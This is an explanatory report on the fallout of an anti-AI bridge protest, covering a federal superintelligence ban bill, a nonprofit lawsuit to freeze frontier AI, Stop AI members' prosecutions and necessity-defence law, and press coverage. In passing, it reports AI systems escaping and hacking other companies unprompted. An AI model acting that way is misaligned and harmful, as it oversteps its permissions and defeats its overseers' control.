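When Reichstadter came down, hardly anyone in American politics supported a permanent ban. Four months later, on 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. OpenAI released Astra the same day. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

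The bill sponsored by Sanders and Casar is close to what Reichstadter asked for, but there is no evidence that he had anything to do with it. Sanders was already holding events on the subject before the climb. In announcing the bill, he and Casar cited that summer's escapes and hacks. They also cited promises to halt that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had made but, in the sponsors' view, had not backed up.

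The main objection to the bill is its breadth. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The usual definition is much narrower and requires AI to far outperform people at nearly everything. The press release also uses a narrower description, of systems that "surpass human intelligence". Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that models already on sale were illegal, particularly when OpenAI's president thought that one of them might be AGI. The libertarian magazine Reason made this objection in the title of a November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Supporters could reply that systems that hack other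 companies unprompted are what the bill is supposed to stop. But if Congress means to outlaw existing products, it should do so openly rather than through an unusual definition of a word that most people associate with the future.

The bill had not become law by early December. Common Dreams reported that a rival proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would only have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents. The Democrats who won Congress in November want more regulation, but Trump favours rapid development and could veto it. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. That ban would fairly precisely target what Stop AI calls the point of no return.

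Trump himself has sought voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that calls for companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks as they train models. It has no deadlines or penalties, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

Four nonprofit groups went to court instead. On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. EconoTimes reported that the groups want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The groups also want to stop the companies from letting AI conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

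The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can sue under it only if they have lost money or property, which is probably why the groups stress that they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups name five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

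Much of the complaint's opening resembles Reichstadter's argument. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners quote the executives' own warnings, argue that nobody can reliably control the technology, and describe a critical moment when AI begins to improve itself. Some of the quotations are old, such as Sam Altman's 2015 remark, made before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world." A newer warning from Anthropic may be more useful to them. In a filing that same week for its stock market listing, the company said the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

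The plaintiffs face serious difficulties. A judge would have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another, and might well think that a state consumer law should not be used to settle the future of AI. An injunction would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. No court had ruled by mid-November. Meanwhile, other plaintiffs have sued the companies, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow down.

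Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to a Reuters report cited by Bot Mutiny. Some heads of AI companies have also said they support slowing down so that safety measures can catch up, ABC News reported. But a pause at one company gains little time if its competitors keep working. Amodei and Hassabis had raised this problem when they made their support for a slowdown conditional on everyone else slowing down too.

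## The criminal cases in Washington and San Francisco

When Reichstadter came down on 6 May, he faced new criminal charges in Washington and others in San Francisco that dated back to 2024. He had missed a San Francisco court date on 5 May. None of his cases has a publicly reported outcome. The best evidence of how his arguments fare in court comes from the trial of a co-defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, whom a San Francisco jury convicted in June 2026.

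### The charges in Washington

Police told the Washington Examiner that they had charged him with "Crowding, Obstructing, or Incommoding", "Unlawful Entry" and "Fail to Obey Officer". All three are misdemeanours, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Unlawful entry is the most serious charge. Under the D.C. Code, a person commits it on public property by entering against the will of whoever is lawfully in charge, or by refusing to leave when told to. The maximum penalty is six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Washington's courts have required prosecutors to show, in addition to an official's order to leave, some other reason why the person had no right to be there, such as a posted rule or a barrier. Otherwise, officials could clear peaceful protesters from any public place.

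That should not be difficult here. The top of an arch is clearly not a walkway, and a court had already sentenced Reichstadter for unlawful entry after his 2022 climb, so he could hardly claim he thought the city allowed it.

"Incommoding", an old word for inconveniencing, means obstructing a street, pavement or entrance and continuing after an officer says to stop. The maximum penalty is 90 days in jail and a $500 fine. Reichstadter has a reasonable defence, since he was never in the road and traffic used all six lanes on Tuesday while he was still on the arch. Prosecutors could answer that he left police no real choice but to close the bridge fully on Friday and Wednesday.

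The third charge usually rests on a city traffic regulation that forbids drivers and pedestrians to disobey a lawful order from an officer authorized to direct traffic. The penalty is much smaller than for the other two charges. He ignored orders to come down from the arch, but his lawyer could argue that those orders were not traffic directions.

The two heavier charges carry a combined maximum of nine months in jail. The D.C. Code also lets a judge exceed the maximum by up to half for someone previously convicted of the same offence, which would raise the limit for unlawful entry alone to nine months. First-time trespassers rarely get close to the maximum, but Reichstadter had trespassed before.

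### What "federal" probably means

Reichstadter gave a different list of charges after his release. Washingtonian mentioned only an unlawful entry charge, which it called "federal", and a District charge of disobeying the police. Readers could take "federal" to mean that he had committed a crime under national law or that his case was in a federal court.

It most likely refers only to who prosecutes him. Washington is not part of a state, and two offices share the work that a local district attorney does elsewhere. The US Attorney, a presidential appointee, prosecutes most adult crime in the name of the United States, including offences that exist only in the D.C. Code. The District's elected attorney general handles breaches of city regulations and some minor offences, including crowding and obstructing.

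Both kinds of case normally go to the same local court. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Criminal Division Court Calendar* (2025) includes an unlawful entry arraignment on a misdemeanour list. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *April 2023 Murder at a Southeast Apartment Complex Results in Guilty Plea* (2025) describes a plea that federal prosecutors obtained before a Superior Court judge in an unrelated murder case.

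Reichstadter's description fits this division. The US Attorney would prosecute the unlawful entry, and the District would prosecute the failure to obey. A charge under federal law is possible, since there is a lot of federal parkland along the Anacostia, but the bridge belongs to the city and the city's police named an offence in the city's code. The US Attorney, who would decide how hard to pursue the more serious charge, is an appointee of the president Reichstadter wanted to remove.

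He did not mention the crowding charge. Prosecutors often drop some of the charges police make on arrest and may have dropped this one, or he or the magazine may have left it out. Of the three charges, he had the best chance of beating this one.

### The 2022 sentence and the June hearing

For the 2022 climb, the Superior Court gave him a suspended sentence of 90 days for unlawful entry, 18 months' probation and a $50 fine, according to court records that The Washington Times found. Because the sentence was suspended, he would have gone to jail only if he violated his probation.

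The newspaper did not say when the judge sentenced him, so it is unclear whether he was still on probation in May 2026. His 18 months would have had to begin after the start of November 2024, more than two years after the climb, which is unlikely for a misdemeanour. If the probation had ended, the court could no longer make him serve the 90 days from that case, but a judge could still count the conviction against him. The sentence for the 2022 climb was lenient, and he had since climbed the same bridge again and stayed four times as long.

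After the 2026 climb he spent about a day in jail. A court stay-away order then barred him from coming within 100 yards (91 metres) of the bridge. "So I can't go climbing without getting in trouble," he told Washingtonian. Taken literally, the order would also stop him from driving across the bridge, which could inconvenience him because he planned to settle in the area.

His next hearing was due on 11 June. There appears to be no published report of the hearing, or of any plea, trial or sentence since. The press covered the protest heavily for a week and then mostly stopped. Misdemeanour cases in Washington often end without publicity, with a plea or a dismissal after community service, so the lack of reports does not suggest that anything unusual happened.

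### The OpenAI blockades

Reichstadter's older charges come from blockades of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. These began by September 2024, although he told KQED that they ran "from October to February" of 2024–25. Stop AI announced on an events page that he and Sam Kirchner would stand trial over three protests in 2024: one that blocked the road outside OpenAI's Third Street offices on 12 September, and two that blocked the entrance to its Florida Street office on 24 September and 21 October.

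The best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025. Protesters locked a steel chain through the front door handles on Third Street and sat down in front. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office (*Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, 2026), OpenAI called 911, and officers told the group that they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, police cited them and cut the chain.

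KALW (2025) reported that three members had chained themselves to the doors in 2024. The District Attorney's version is more reliable because it relies on trial evidence, and a KQED reporter saw Reichstadter put the chain on the doors.

The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. This made it safer and less disruptive, but it also meant that the protesters stopped hardly anyone from working. That weakened their legal defence, because the group had planned from the start to argue that it was preventing something. Just before locking the doors, Reichstadter told the crowd that they had "the right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives.

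The trial over the 2024 protests was due on 6 January 2025, though Stop AI expected a delay of a few weeks. By that autumn, the plan was to try Reichstadter, Kirchner and Kaufmyn together from 21 November. The date then slipped to 5 December and later to 29 January 2026. KQED reported that the defendants did not deny what they had done. They wanted a trial because it would draw attention to their cause.

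### The subpoena for Sam Altman

In November 2025, a man climbed onto the stage of a San Francisco theatre where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The man held out an envelope and said he had "a subpoena for Sam Altman", an order to appear as a witness.

An investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, served Sam Altman with the subpoena onstage, though it looked like a stunt by Stop AI. The office said it had already tried to deliver the subpoena at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. The public setting helped Stop AI, and the story made national news.

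The defence wanted Altman to testify because of what he had said about AI. Kaufmyn cited his remark that the worst case would be "lights out for all of us". If the head of the company agreed under oath that its product might kill everyone, jurors would find it harder to dismiss the protesters as cranks. Reichstadter wanted a stronger admission. He told KQED that Altman would have to testify "that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity", though any competent lawyer would have advised Altman not to say this.

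Quartz reported that Altman now had to appear, but his lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. Gazetteer SF reported that a judge quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn hoped to issue it again if the court allowed her to argue necessity, but there is no report that Altman testified.

The court's reasons are not public. Judges are usually reluctant to call a chief executive who knows nothing first-hand about the alleged crime, and Altman's warnings were already on record. The defence also wanted his evidence partly to show that it should be allowed to argue necessity, but that evidence mattered only if the judge allowed the argument.

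### Kirchner's disappearance

Kirchner, then 27, missed the hearing on 21 November, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. The same day, OpenAI locked down its offices over threats that authorities believed he had made. KQED credits *Wired* with first reporting the lockdown. The next day, Stop AI published its own warning about him, adding that it still cared about him.

Nobody in Stop AI had seen him by the time Kaufmyn went on trial. When a reporter asked about him at a press conference before the trial, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and told him, "We're worried about you and we really care about you." There are no reports that police have found him or that prosecutors have charged him over the alleged assault or threats.

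His disappearance hurt the defence because the three had planned to present themselves to a jury as peaceful people with a frightening but reasonable belief. Two weeks before the trial was due to start, one of them was missing and the police were warning OpenAI about him. A judge would normally keep out evidence about someone else's later conduct, so jurors in Kaufmyn's case may never have heard his name in court, but some could easily have seen the news.

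### Reichstadter's arrest and the missed court date

A judge had also ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI. On 3 December 2025 he announced on X that he would protest there again, and police arrested him outside the headquarters the next day. On 5 December, the day his trial had been due to begin, he was in San Francisco County Jail without bond.

He had told reporters two weeks earlier that he was willing to go to jail, according to KALW. The arrest probably hurt his legal position more than the blockades had. Blocking a door is a minor offence, and many judges have some sympathy for people who do it peacefully. Disobeying a court order is a separate misdemeanour in California, and it gives a judge reason to doubt any promise the defendant makes. The arrest may also matter in Washington, where the court was relying on the same kind of order.

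He was free again by the following spring. His next known court date in San Francisco was 5 May, when he was on the arch. "I didn't quite make it," he told Washingtonian, laughing. The magazine reported that he now had warrants in San Francisco and planned to deal with them that week.

Hurrying was sensible because deliberately missing court to avoid a case is a further misdemeanour in California. The law presumes that motive if a defendant deliberately stays away for more than 14 days. Reichstadter had an unusually good answer to that presumption for the first day, since thousands of people knew where he was. But he had chosen to be there, and he had told journalists on Monday that he might stay another day or two.

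It is unclear which of those cases the 5 May hearing concerned, whether he cleared the warrants, or what resulted from the December arrest. He spoke at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial but did not stand trial with her, and no report explains why the court separated them. In August several news outlets described Kaufmyn as the first person jailed for protesting against AI. If they were right, he had not been sentenced to jail for the blockades by then.

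### Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She says she learned at a series of presentations that AI might end human life much sooner than most people thought. She told KQED in November 2025 that she and her co-defendants saw "a credible risk of human extinction" in as little as one to three years.

The jury found her guilty on all four counts over the blockade of 22 February. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) lists the counts as interfering with OpenAI's business, trespassing in order to interfere with it, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse during a riot.

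Nobody rioted, though the last charge makes it sound as if someone did. The section of the California Penal Code on refusing to disperse applies to a riot or to an "unlawful assembly", which can be as few as two people who gather to do something illegal. Sitting in front of a locked door with friends and ignoring a police order to leave is enough to violate it.

The jury convicted Kaufmyn on four counts, but Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the conviction for interfering with a business, and the other three stood. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said he did so "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). The law on interfering with a business covers only businesses that are open to the public and exempts people whose activity the state or federal constitution protects, which may explain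 the dismissal. The trespass law has no such exemption and requires only that a person entered the property intending to interfere.

Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. She would serve seven, Mishaan said, because each day in custody counted as two. Kaufmyn had faced up to a year and had guessed she would get about 30 days. She also had to stay 20 yards (18 metres) away from OpenAI's headquarters, a condition Mishaan planned to challenge, and pay fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She entered jail on 14 August, according to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

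That article says she is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, and Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* says much the same. But Reichstadter had been held in a San Francisco jail over an AI protest eight months earlier, while he waited for a hearing. Kaufmyn seems to have been the first person sentenced to jail for such a protest, which is how Holdo (2026) puts it in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*

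District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Max Tegmark, the physicist who had spoken at the Sanders event, called the trial farcical. Holdo reported that he thought it absurd that a 69-year-old should go to jail for peaceful protest while AI executives who warn that their own products could cause extinction do not.

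Jenkins's description seems strained for a chain on the front door of a closed office, although a locked exit can be dangerous in a fire. Tegmark's complaint is about the law's priorities. No statute makes it a crime to build a technology that might be catastrophic, so a prosecutor could not have charged the executives instead. His comparison is a good argument for passing such a statute, but Kaufmyn needed a defence under existing law.

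### The necessity defence

That defence was necessity, the argument that breaking a law was justified because it prevented a greater, imminent harm. The usual example is someone who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant must prove six things, each as more likely than not. The table gives a rough judgement of how each applies to the blockade and the bridge.

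| What the defendant must prove | OpenAI blockade | Bridge protest |
|---|---|---|
| It was an emergency, and the act was meant to prevent significant harm | Doubtful | Doubtful for AI, stronger for the war |
| There was no adequate legal alternative | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided | Met | Probably met |
| The defendant really believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm | Probably met | Doubtful |
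| A reasonable person would have believed so too | Fails | Fails |
| The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Met | Met |

The argument fails if any one of the six requirements is missing. The judge can also keep it from the jury if there is not enough evidence for one of them, and judges often do so in protest cases.

#### Whether the jury could consider it

No published account reports whether Begert instructed Kaufmyn's jurors on necessity. Mishaan had planned to ask for the instruction, and Kaufmyn had expected the trial to last about ten days if Begert agreed and less if he did not.

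Some evidence suggests that the jury heard at least part of the argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned about AI for years, testified as her expert witness. His views on AI would have had little to do with whether she sat in front of a door. Another judge had limited such testimony that spring. In Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI, the federal judge told lawyers that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). But that case was a business dispute between former partners, and the risk of extinction was mostly irrelevant to it.

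An Israeli report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), says the jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. This could mean that they considered necessity and rejected it, or just be a journalist's way of saying that they convicted her.

A judge can allow expert testimony and still keep the jury from considering a necessity defense. In 2016 a judge in Washington State let experts testify about climate change for five activists who had blocked an oil train, then told the jury not to consider necessity. Something similar may have happened in Kaufmyn's case. She said she was surprised by the verdict "given the testimony we had" from Russell, which suggests she thought jurors were free to act on it.

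#### Why it is hard to win

Even if the judge gave the instruction and the jury believed everything Russell could have told them about the danger of AI, Kaufmyn could still have lost, because she had to show that locking the door was a reasonable way to prevent that danger.

The blockade delayed OpenAI very little, if at all. The offices were shut, police removed the chain, and training an AI model does not depend on people using a particular entrance. When Reichstadter later listed the blockades' achievements to KQED, he said they had "gotten attention around the world" and led to the subpoena. Those results help a campaign by persuading other people to act, but courts do not usually count that as preventing a harm.

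The emergency requirement is more open to dispute. Prosecutors can say that a risk spread over one to three years is not an emergency. Kaufmyn could fairly reply that what matters is the last moment when anyone can still act, just as a person who sees a dam cracking does not have to wait for the flood. But she would need evidence that 22 February 2025 was near that moment, and even experts who share her fear disagree by years about the timing.

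She also had legal alternatives. She could have protested on the pavement a few feet away and, more importantly, she could have lobbied politicians. She acknowledged this after the trial, when she told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She might answer that lobbying had not worked and that time was short. Courts have generally not accepted this argument, since almost everyone who breaks the law in protest has already failed to get what they want by legal means.

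On rare occasions, juries have acquitted protesters who argued that they were trying to stop a crime. In 1987 a Massachusetts jury acquitted Amy Carter, daughter of former president Jimmy Carter, and others who had occupied a university building to protest against CIA recruitment. The judge had let them argue that they were trying to stop the agency's crimes in Central America. Such verdicts depend heavily on a judge willing to let the jury hear the argument.

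#### The same test on the bridge

It is not known whether Reichstadter has tried to plead necessity in Washington, where the courts recognise a somewhat different form of the defence from California's. A judge would probably decide his case without a jury, because Washington generally grants jury trials only for offences that carry a maximum of more than about six months in jail. California grants them to anyone facing a misdemeanour charge.

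His case would be better than Kaufmyn's in that he would not need a forecast to show harm. The war had already killed thousands of people, and the US and Iran fired on each other while he was on the arch. He could also argue that the war was probably illegal, so he was not just objecting to a lawful policy he disliked. But most of the bombing had stopped on 7 April, and judges try hard to avoid ruling on whether a war is legal, particularly in a trespass case.

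Closing the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge was much less directly linked to the harm than the blockade at OpenAI, which at least obstructed the company supposedly causing the danger. The bridge carries commuters and baseball fans, and closing it had no effect on the blockade of Iran or on any AI laboratory.

A federal appeals court considered a very similar case in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), in which the defendants had disrupted a tax office in Arizona to protest against US involvement in El Salvador. The judges ruled that the necessity defense is never available for what they called indirect civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law other than the one they object to. They reasoned that such a protest cannot stop the harm by itself, because someone else, usually Congress, has to act, and that asking Congress to act is always a legal alternative. The ruling does not bind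 the Superior Court in Washington, but its reasoning would be hard for Reichstadter to rebut.

Some critics consider the *Schoon* rule too broad because it assumes that Congress is always able to respond. What happened in June 2026 supports their objection, since both chambers voted to end the war and the president continued it. But a court would judge Reichstadter by what he could reasonably have believed in the first week of May, when Congress was still voting on the question and the Senate had come within a few votes of passing a resolution.

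His own statements would also weaken a necessity defence. It required him to believe that climbing the arch was necessary to prevent the harm, but he wrote to supporters that one man on a bridge was "relatively powerless", and he told Democracy Now! that simply trying counted as success. A prosecutor could use both statements to question what harm he had thought he was preventing. He never claimed that the climb itself would end the war or stop AI. He said it was a call for other people to do so, which the necessity defence does not cover.

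Reichstadter could still use the same facts to ask for a lighter sentence. A judge who rejects necessity can take into account that a defendant was sincere, hurt nobody and came down when he said he would. Kaufmyn's sentence of two weeks, when the maximum was a year, suggests that Begert may have taken similar facts into account. But Reichstadter would have an earlier conviction for climbing the same bridge, an alleged breach of a court order and a missed court date on his record.

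## Public reaction and what is known about the protest's effect

Reichstadter climbed the bridge to urge other people to act, so the protest's effect depended on what they heard about it. Most people learned of his demands from the news, which focused much more on the war than on AI.

### How the coverage divided his demands

The table compares ten written reports that eight American outlets published between 1 and 6 May. They include the first story in The Washington Times (2026), Democracy Now!'s short item *Protester Remains on D.C. Bridge for Fifth Consecutive Day* (2026), and two accounts of the descent, from WTOP (2026) and Fox News (2026). The reports are not a random sample, and they leave out television and social media, where many people probably followed the story.

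| Report | Cause named in headline | Causes in the text, in order | Explains his fear of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Times, 1 May | War | War (AI only in an embedded post) | No |
| Common Dreams, 2 May | War | War, AI | Yes |
| Fox News, 2 May | None | War, AI | Yes, at length |
| Washington Examiner, 4 May | None | War, Trump, AI | No |
| Small (WTOP), 4 May | None | War | No |
| Democracy Now!, 5 May | War | War | No |
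| Associated Press, 6 May | AI, war | AI, war | No |
| WTOP, 6 May | None | AI, wars in Iran and Palestine | No |
| Fox News, 6 May | War | War, AI | Briefly |
| FOX 5 DC, 6 May | None | War, AI in warfare | No |

Four headlines named only the war, one named both causes, and none named AI alone. Three of the ten reports did not mention AI in their own words. The two reports that put AI first did not explain what the protester was afraid of.

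Of the ten reports, only the one in Common Dreams mentioned his demand that governments permanently ban AGI and superintelligence, and it did so at the end. Fox News gave AI the most space, including his argument about nuclear rivals, but left out the ban. Other coverage did include it. For example, The Washington Times (2026) quoted his call for a ban in a second story on 2 May, but three days later the paper again introduced him as a man who opposed a war with Iran.

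On Sunday FOX 5 DC listed a global ban on AI among the protester's demands, but on Wednesday it wrote that he was protesting against "the use of artificial intelligence in warfare". The Wednesday version differs from his actual demand, because a ban on military AI would still let companies build a superintelligence for civilian use.

Common Dreams called Reichstadter a "peace activist", the Washington Examiner called him an "anti-Trump protester" and WTOP called him a "Florida man". These labels roughly follow the outlets' politics, but the attention they gave to AI does not. Fox News, which is conservative, explained his fear of AI in both of its stories, while the left-leaning Democracy Now! omitted AI from its news item and discussed it only in the later interview.

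Reichstadter was partly responsible for the imbalance. He opened his first video with the war and the removal of the administration, and Democracy Now! quoted that sentence. He also kept adding causes, telling TRT World that he wanted "hands off Lebanon, hands off Palestine", according to GB News, and ending his farewell post with "Free DC!" A short report on a traffic problem could mention the Iran war without explaining it, but had little room for the definition and argument most readers would need to make sense of a ban on superintelligence.

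### Supporters and critics

Small reported that people gathered at the bridge on Monday to cheer the protester on. GB News described a small group on Tuesday, and Associated Press photographs show supporters there on Wednesday. None of these sources includes a head count. DW suggested that the supporters helped change his mind about leaving on Monday.

The protest's best-known supporter was Medea Benjamin, a co-founder of CODEPINK. She called Reichstadter's climb "a beautiful act of profound civil disobedience" and told him over the phone that he represented the majority of Americans, Common Dreams reported. A Washington Post/ABC News/Ipsos poll released on the day he climbed supported her claim on the war, with more than 60% of Americans calling it a mistake. Benjamin feared that the bombing was about to start again, and Reichstadter was one of the few people visibly representing that majority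 at the time. She asked him for a message about Iran, and the published parts of their conversation do not mention AI.

Her support associated the protest with CODEPINK. The Washington Times reported that the State Department had linked the group to Chinese government influence operations in a report to Congress. That is an allegation, and the newspaper did not report any connection between Reichstadter and China.

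Critics are harder to find in the ten reports, none of which quotes a politician, an AI company or an angry driver. GB News mentioned "a wider divide in public opinion over the disruption" but cited no poll and quoted nobody. Fox News used the word "stunt" in its headline and asked the police what the response had cost, but they declined to say.

The news site Racket News carried Ford Fischer's film of the protest with an introduction by Collard. One reader commented that he could support this protest because Reichstadter was "mostly only inconveniencing himself". Another joked that Reichstadter would never win a foundation grant without adding climate change to his list. Two readers don't represent the public, but the first noticed a factor that matters in research on protest, namely how much a tactic seems to hurt other people.

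### The Iranian tributes

On 2 May Explosive Media, a Tehran outlet that makes Lego-style videos mocking Trump, released a short one with Reichstadter as the hero. It wrote alongside the video, "Your dignity stands taller than the place you stood." Common Dreams, which called the outlet independent, reported that the outlet told him in a separate post that "side by side, we will celebrate peace and victory together".

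That description is doubtful. RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, an analysis by a Canadian government unit that tracks foreign information operations, links the outlet directly to the Iranian state. It identifies a man who appears in more than 20 of the outlet's Persian-language videos. During the 2024 presidential campaign, he worked on the social media team of Saeed Jalili, a candidate and the Supreme Leader's representative on Iran's national security council. In June 2025 an account belonging to Jalili directed followers to the man's work at Explosive Media.

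The outlet denies any link to the state and says it depends on donations from its audience, but RTÉ's *Slopaganda* notes that a spokesperson told the BBC the Iranian government was a "customer". There is good evidence of a close relationship, weaker evidence that officials order particular videos, and no evidence that anyone in government asked for this one.

RRM Canada estimates that Explosive Media's Lego-style videos reached at least 83 million viewers in March 2026. There is no published audience figure for the Reichstadter video, which came out two months later.

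Explosive Media was trying to persuade Westerners that the war was shameful, so an American who accused his own government of mass murder was obviously useful to it. The published text of its tribute leaves out everything about him that was less useful. On the day the tribute appeared, he criticised Iran's government in his interview with Fox News. That government's forces had killed thousands of people after protests earlier in the year, according to a UN estimate that RTÉ cites. The tribute was also probably made with generative AI, which he wanted to stop, because Explosive Media uses it to make its Lego-style videos.

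The Tehran Times, an English-language daily, also published an essay about him. State Media Monitor's *Islamic Ideology Dissemination Organization (IIDO)* places the newspaper under a state body whose director the Supreme Leader appoints, and estimates that the state funds about three quarters of that body's media costs. The essay is therefore closer to an official view than anything from Explosive Media.

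Nothing suggests that Reichstadter sought this attention. The tributes could have given his opponents an easy way to dismiss him, but they seem to have made little difference in the United States, and none of the ten reports mentions them.

### What changed afterwards

Reichstadter told Democracy Now! that "doing what's right is the success", along with accepting the consequences. These are reasonable standards for judging whether he acted well, but they cannot show whether he influenced anyone.

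His other standard, set out in his farewell post, is easier to test. He hoped the protest would serve as "fuel for greater commitment and action". About a week later, he said that hundreds of people had written to him, some from abroad, and he told Washingtonian that encouraging people was the point. He said the next step was "organizing actual mass action". FOX 5 DC reported that supporters had also asked how they could contribute to his legal defence, but nobody has published a total for any donations.

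The messages are decent evidence that Reichstadter moved some people, but they don't show what those people did next. The mass action he called for did not follow. In October, Berrigan (2026) wrote in *Where Are the Iran War Protests?* that no mass movement against the war had materialised, although the war was deeply unpopular. Berrigan, a veteran of the peace movement, argues that there is plenty of resistance for those who know where to look, and that older activists miss it because they expect marches. That may be right, but Reichstadter had called for a withdrawal of cooperation large enough to bring down a government, which even those activists would be likely to notice.

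Stop AI did not visibly grow either. About 20 people came to its press conference outside San Francisco's City Hall that summer, after the court sentenced Wynd Kaufmyn to jail. Gazetteer SF wrote that the group had struggled to attract support in the city despite growing public anger about data centres. This is weak evidence about the bridge protest's effect, because the protest took place on the other side of the country, Reichstadter may no longer have belonged to the group, and there is no comparable count from just before the climb. The group has not published membership figures that would show whether it grew.

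Polls are of little use in measuring the protest's effect. Most Americans already opposed the war when he climbed the bridge, and the surveys from later in the year used different questions. No pollster seems to have asked people whether they had heard of him.

The government may have appeared to meet one of his demands on 15 June, when the war officially ended with the signing of a memorandum of understanding, according to Caffier's *Using Grok to Bomb Iran and the Twisted Dream of Causing Death* (2026). There is no sign that the protest had anything to do with the agreement. By 17 July, US forces were attacking bridges in southern Iran and Iran was hitting targets across the Gulf, according to taz's *Nachrichten im Irankrieg* (2026).

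The same goes for the June votes in Congress and for Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Both grew out of efforts that began before the climb and would probably have happened without the protester.

A small effect could easily have gone unnoticed because so much else happened in those months. Someone who saw the protest and joined a campaign six months later would not show up in any of this evidence. But a large effect should have left some trace, and there isn't one.

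### Research on disruptive protest

Nobody measured the climb's effect directly, so the best evidence comes from studies of other protests. The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measure different things.

#### Support for the protesters

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested how people respond to extreme protest, which they defined as action that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. In six experiments, participants learned about a movement that used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to Trump.

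In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics. In five, they also supported its cause less. They tended to see the tactics as immoral, which made them feel less connected to the activists and less inclined to identify with them. People who already agreed with the cause reacted much like people who did not.

Friday's rush hour fits this definition of extreme protest fairly well, but Tuesday does not, because traffic was using every lane and only Reichstadter was in danger. The backlash was therefore probably strongest among drivers on the first day and weaker among people who read about a man going without food in a tent. The experiments are also limited because everyone in them had to learn about the movement, whichever tactic it used. In reality, almost nobody would have heard of Reichstadter if he had stood on the pavement with a sign.

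Eric Shuman and colleagues reported a more favourable result for disruption in *Disrupting the System Constructively* (2021). They compared ordinary legal protest, nonviolent rule-breaking, and violence across several conflicts. Nonviolent rule-breaking worked best on people who resisted change, as long as observers thought the protesters had constructive intentions. The disruption put pressure on these people, and the perceived good intentions kept them from simply wanting to punish the protesters.

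By this account, the wordless banner was a mistake, because it gave drivers stuck on South Capitol Street no hint of his intentions.

#### Support for moderate groups

Protesters can be unpopular and still help their cause. A movement's more radical members can raise or lower support for its moderates, a change known as the radical flank effect.

In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another from the same movement, which was either moderate or radical. When the other group used radical tactics, the moderate group gained support because it looked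 more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

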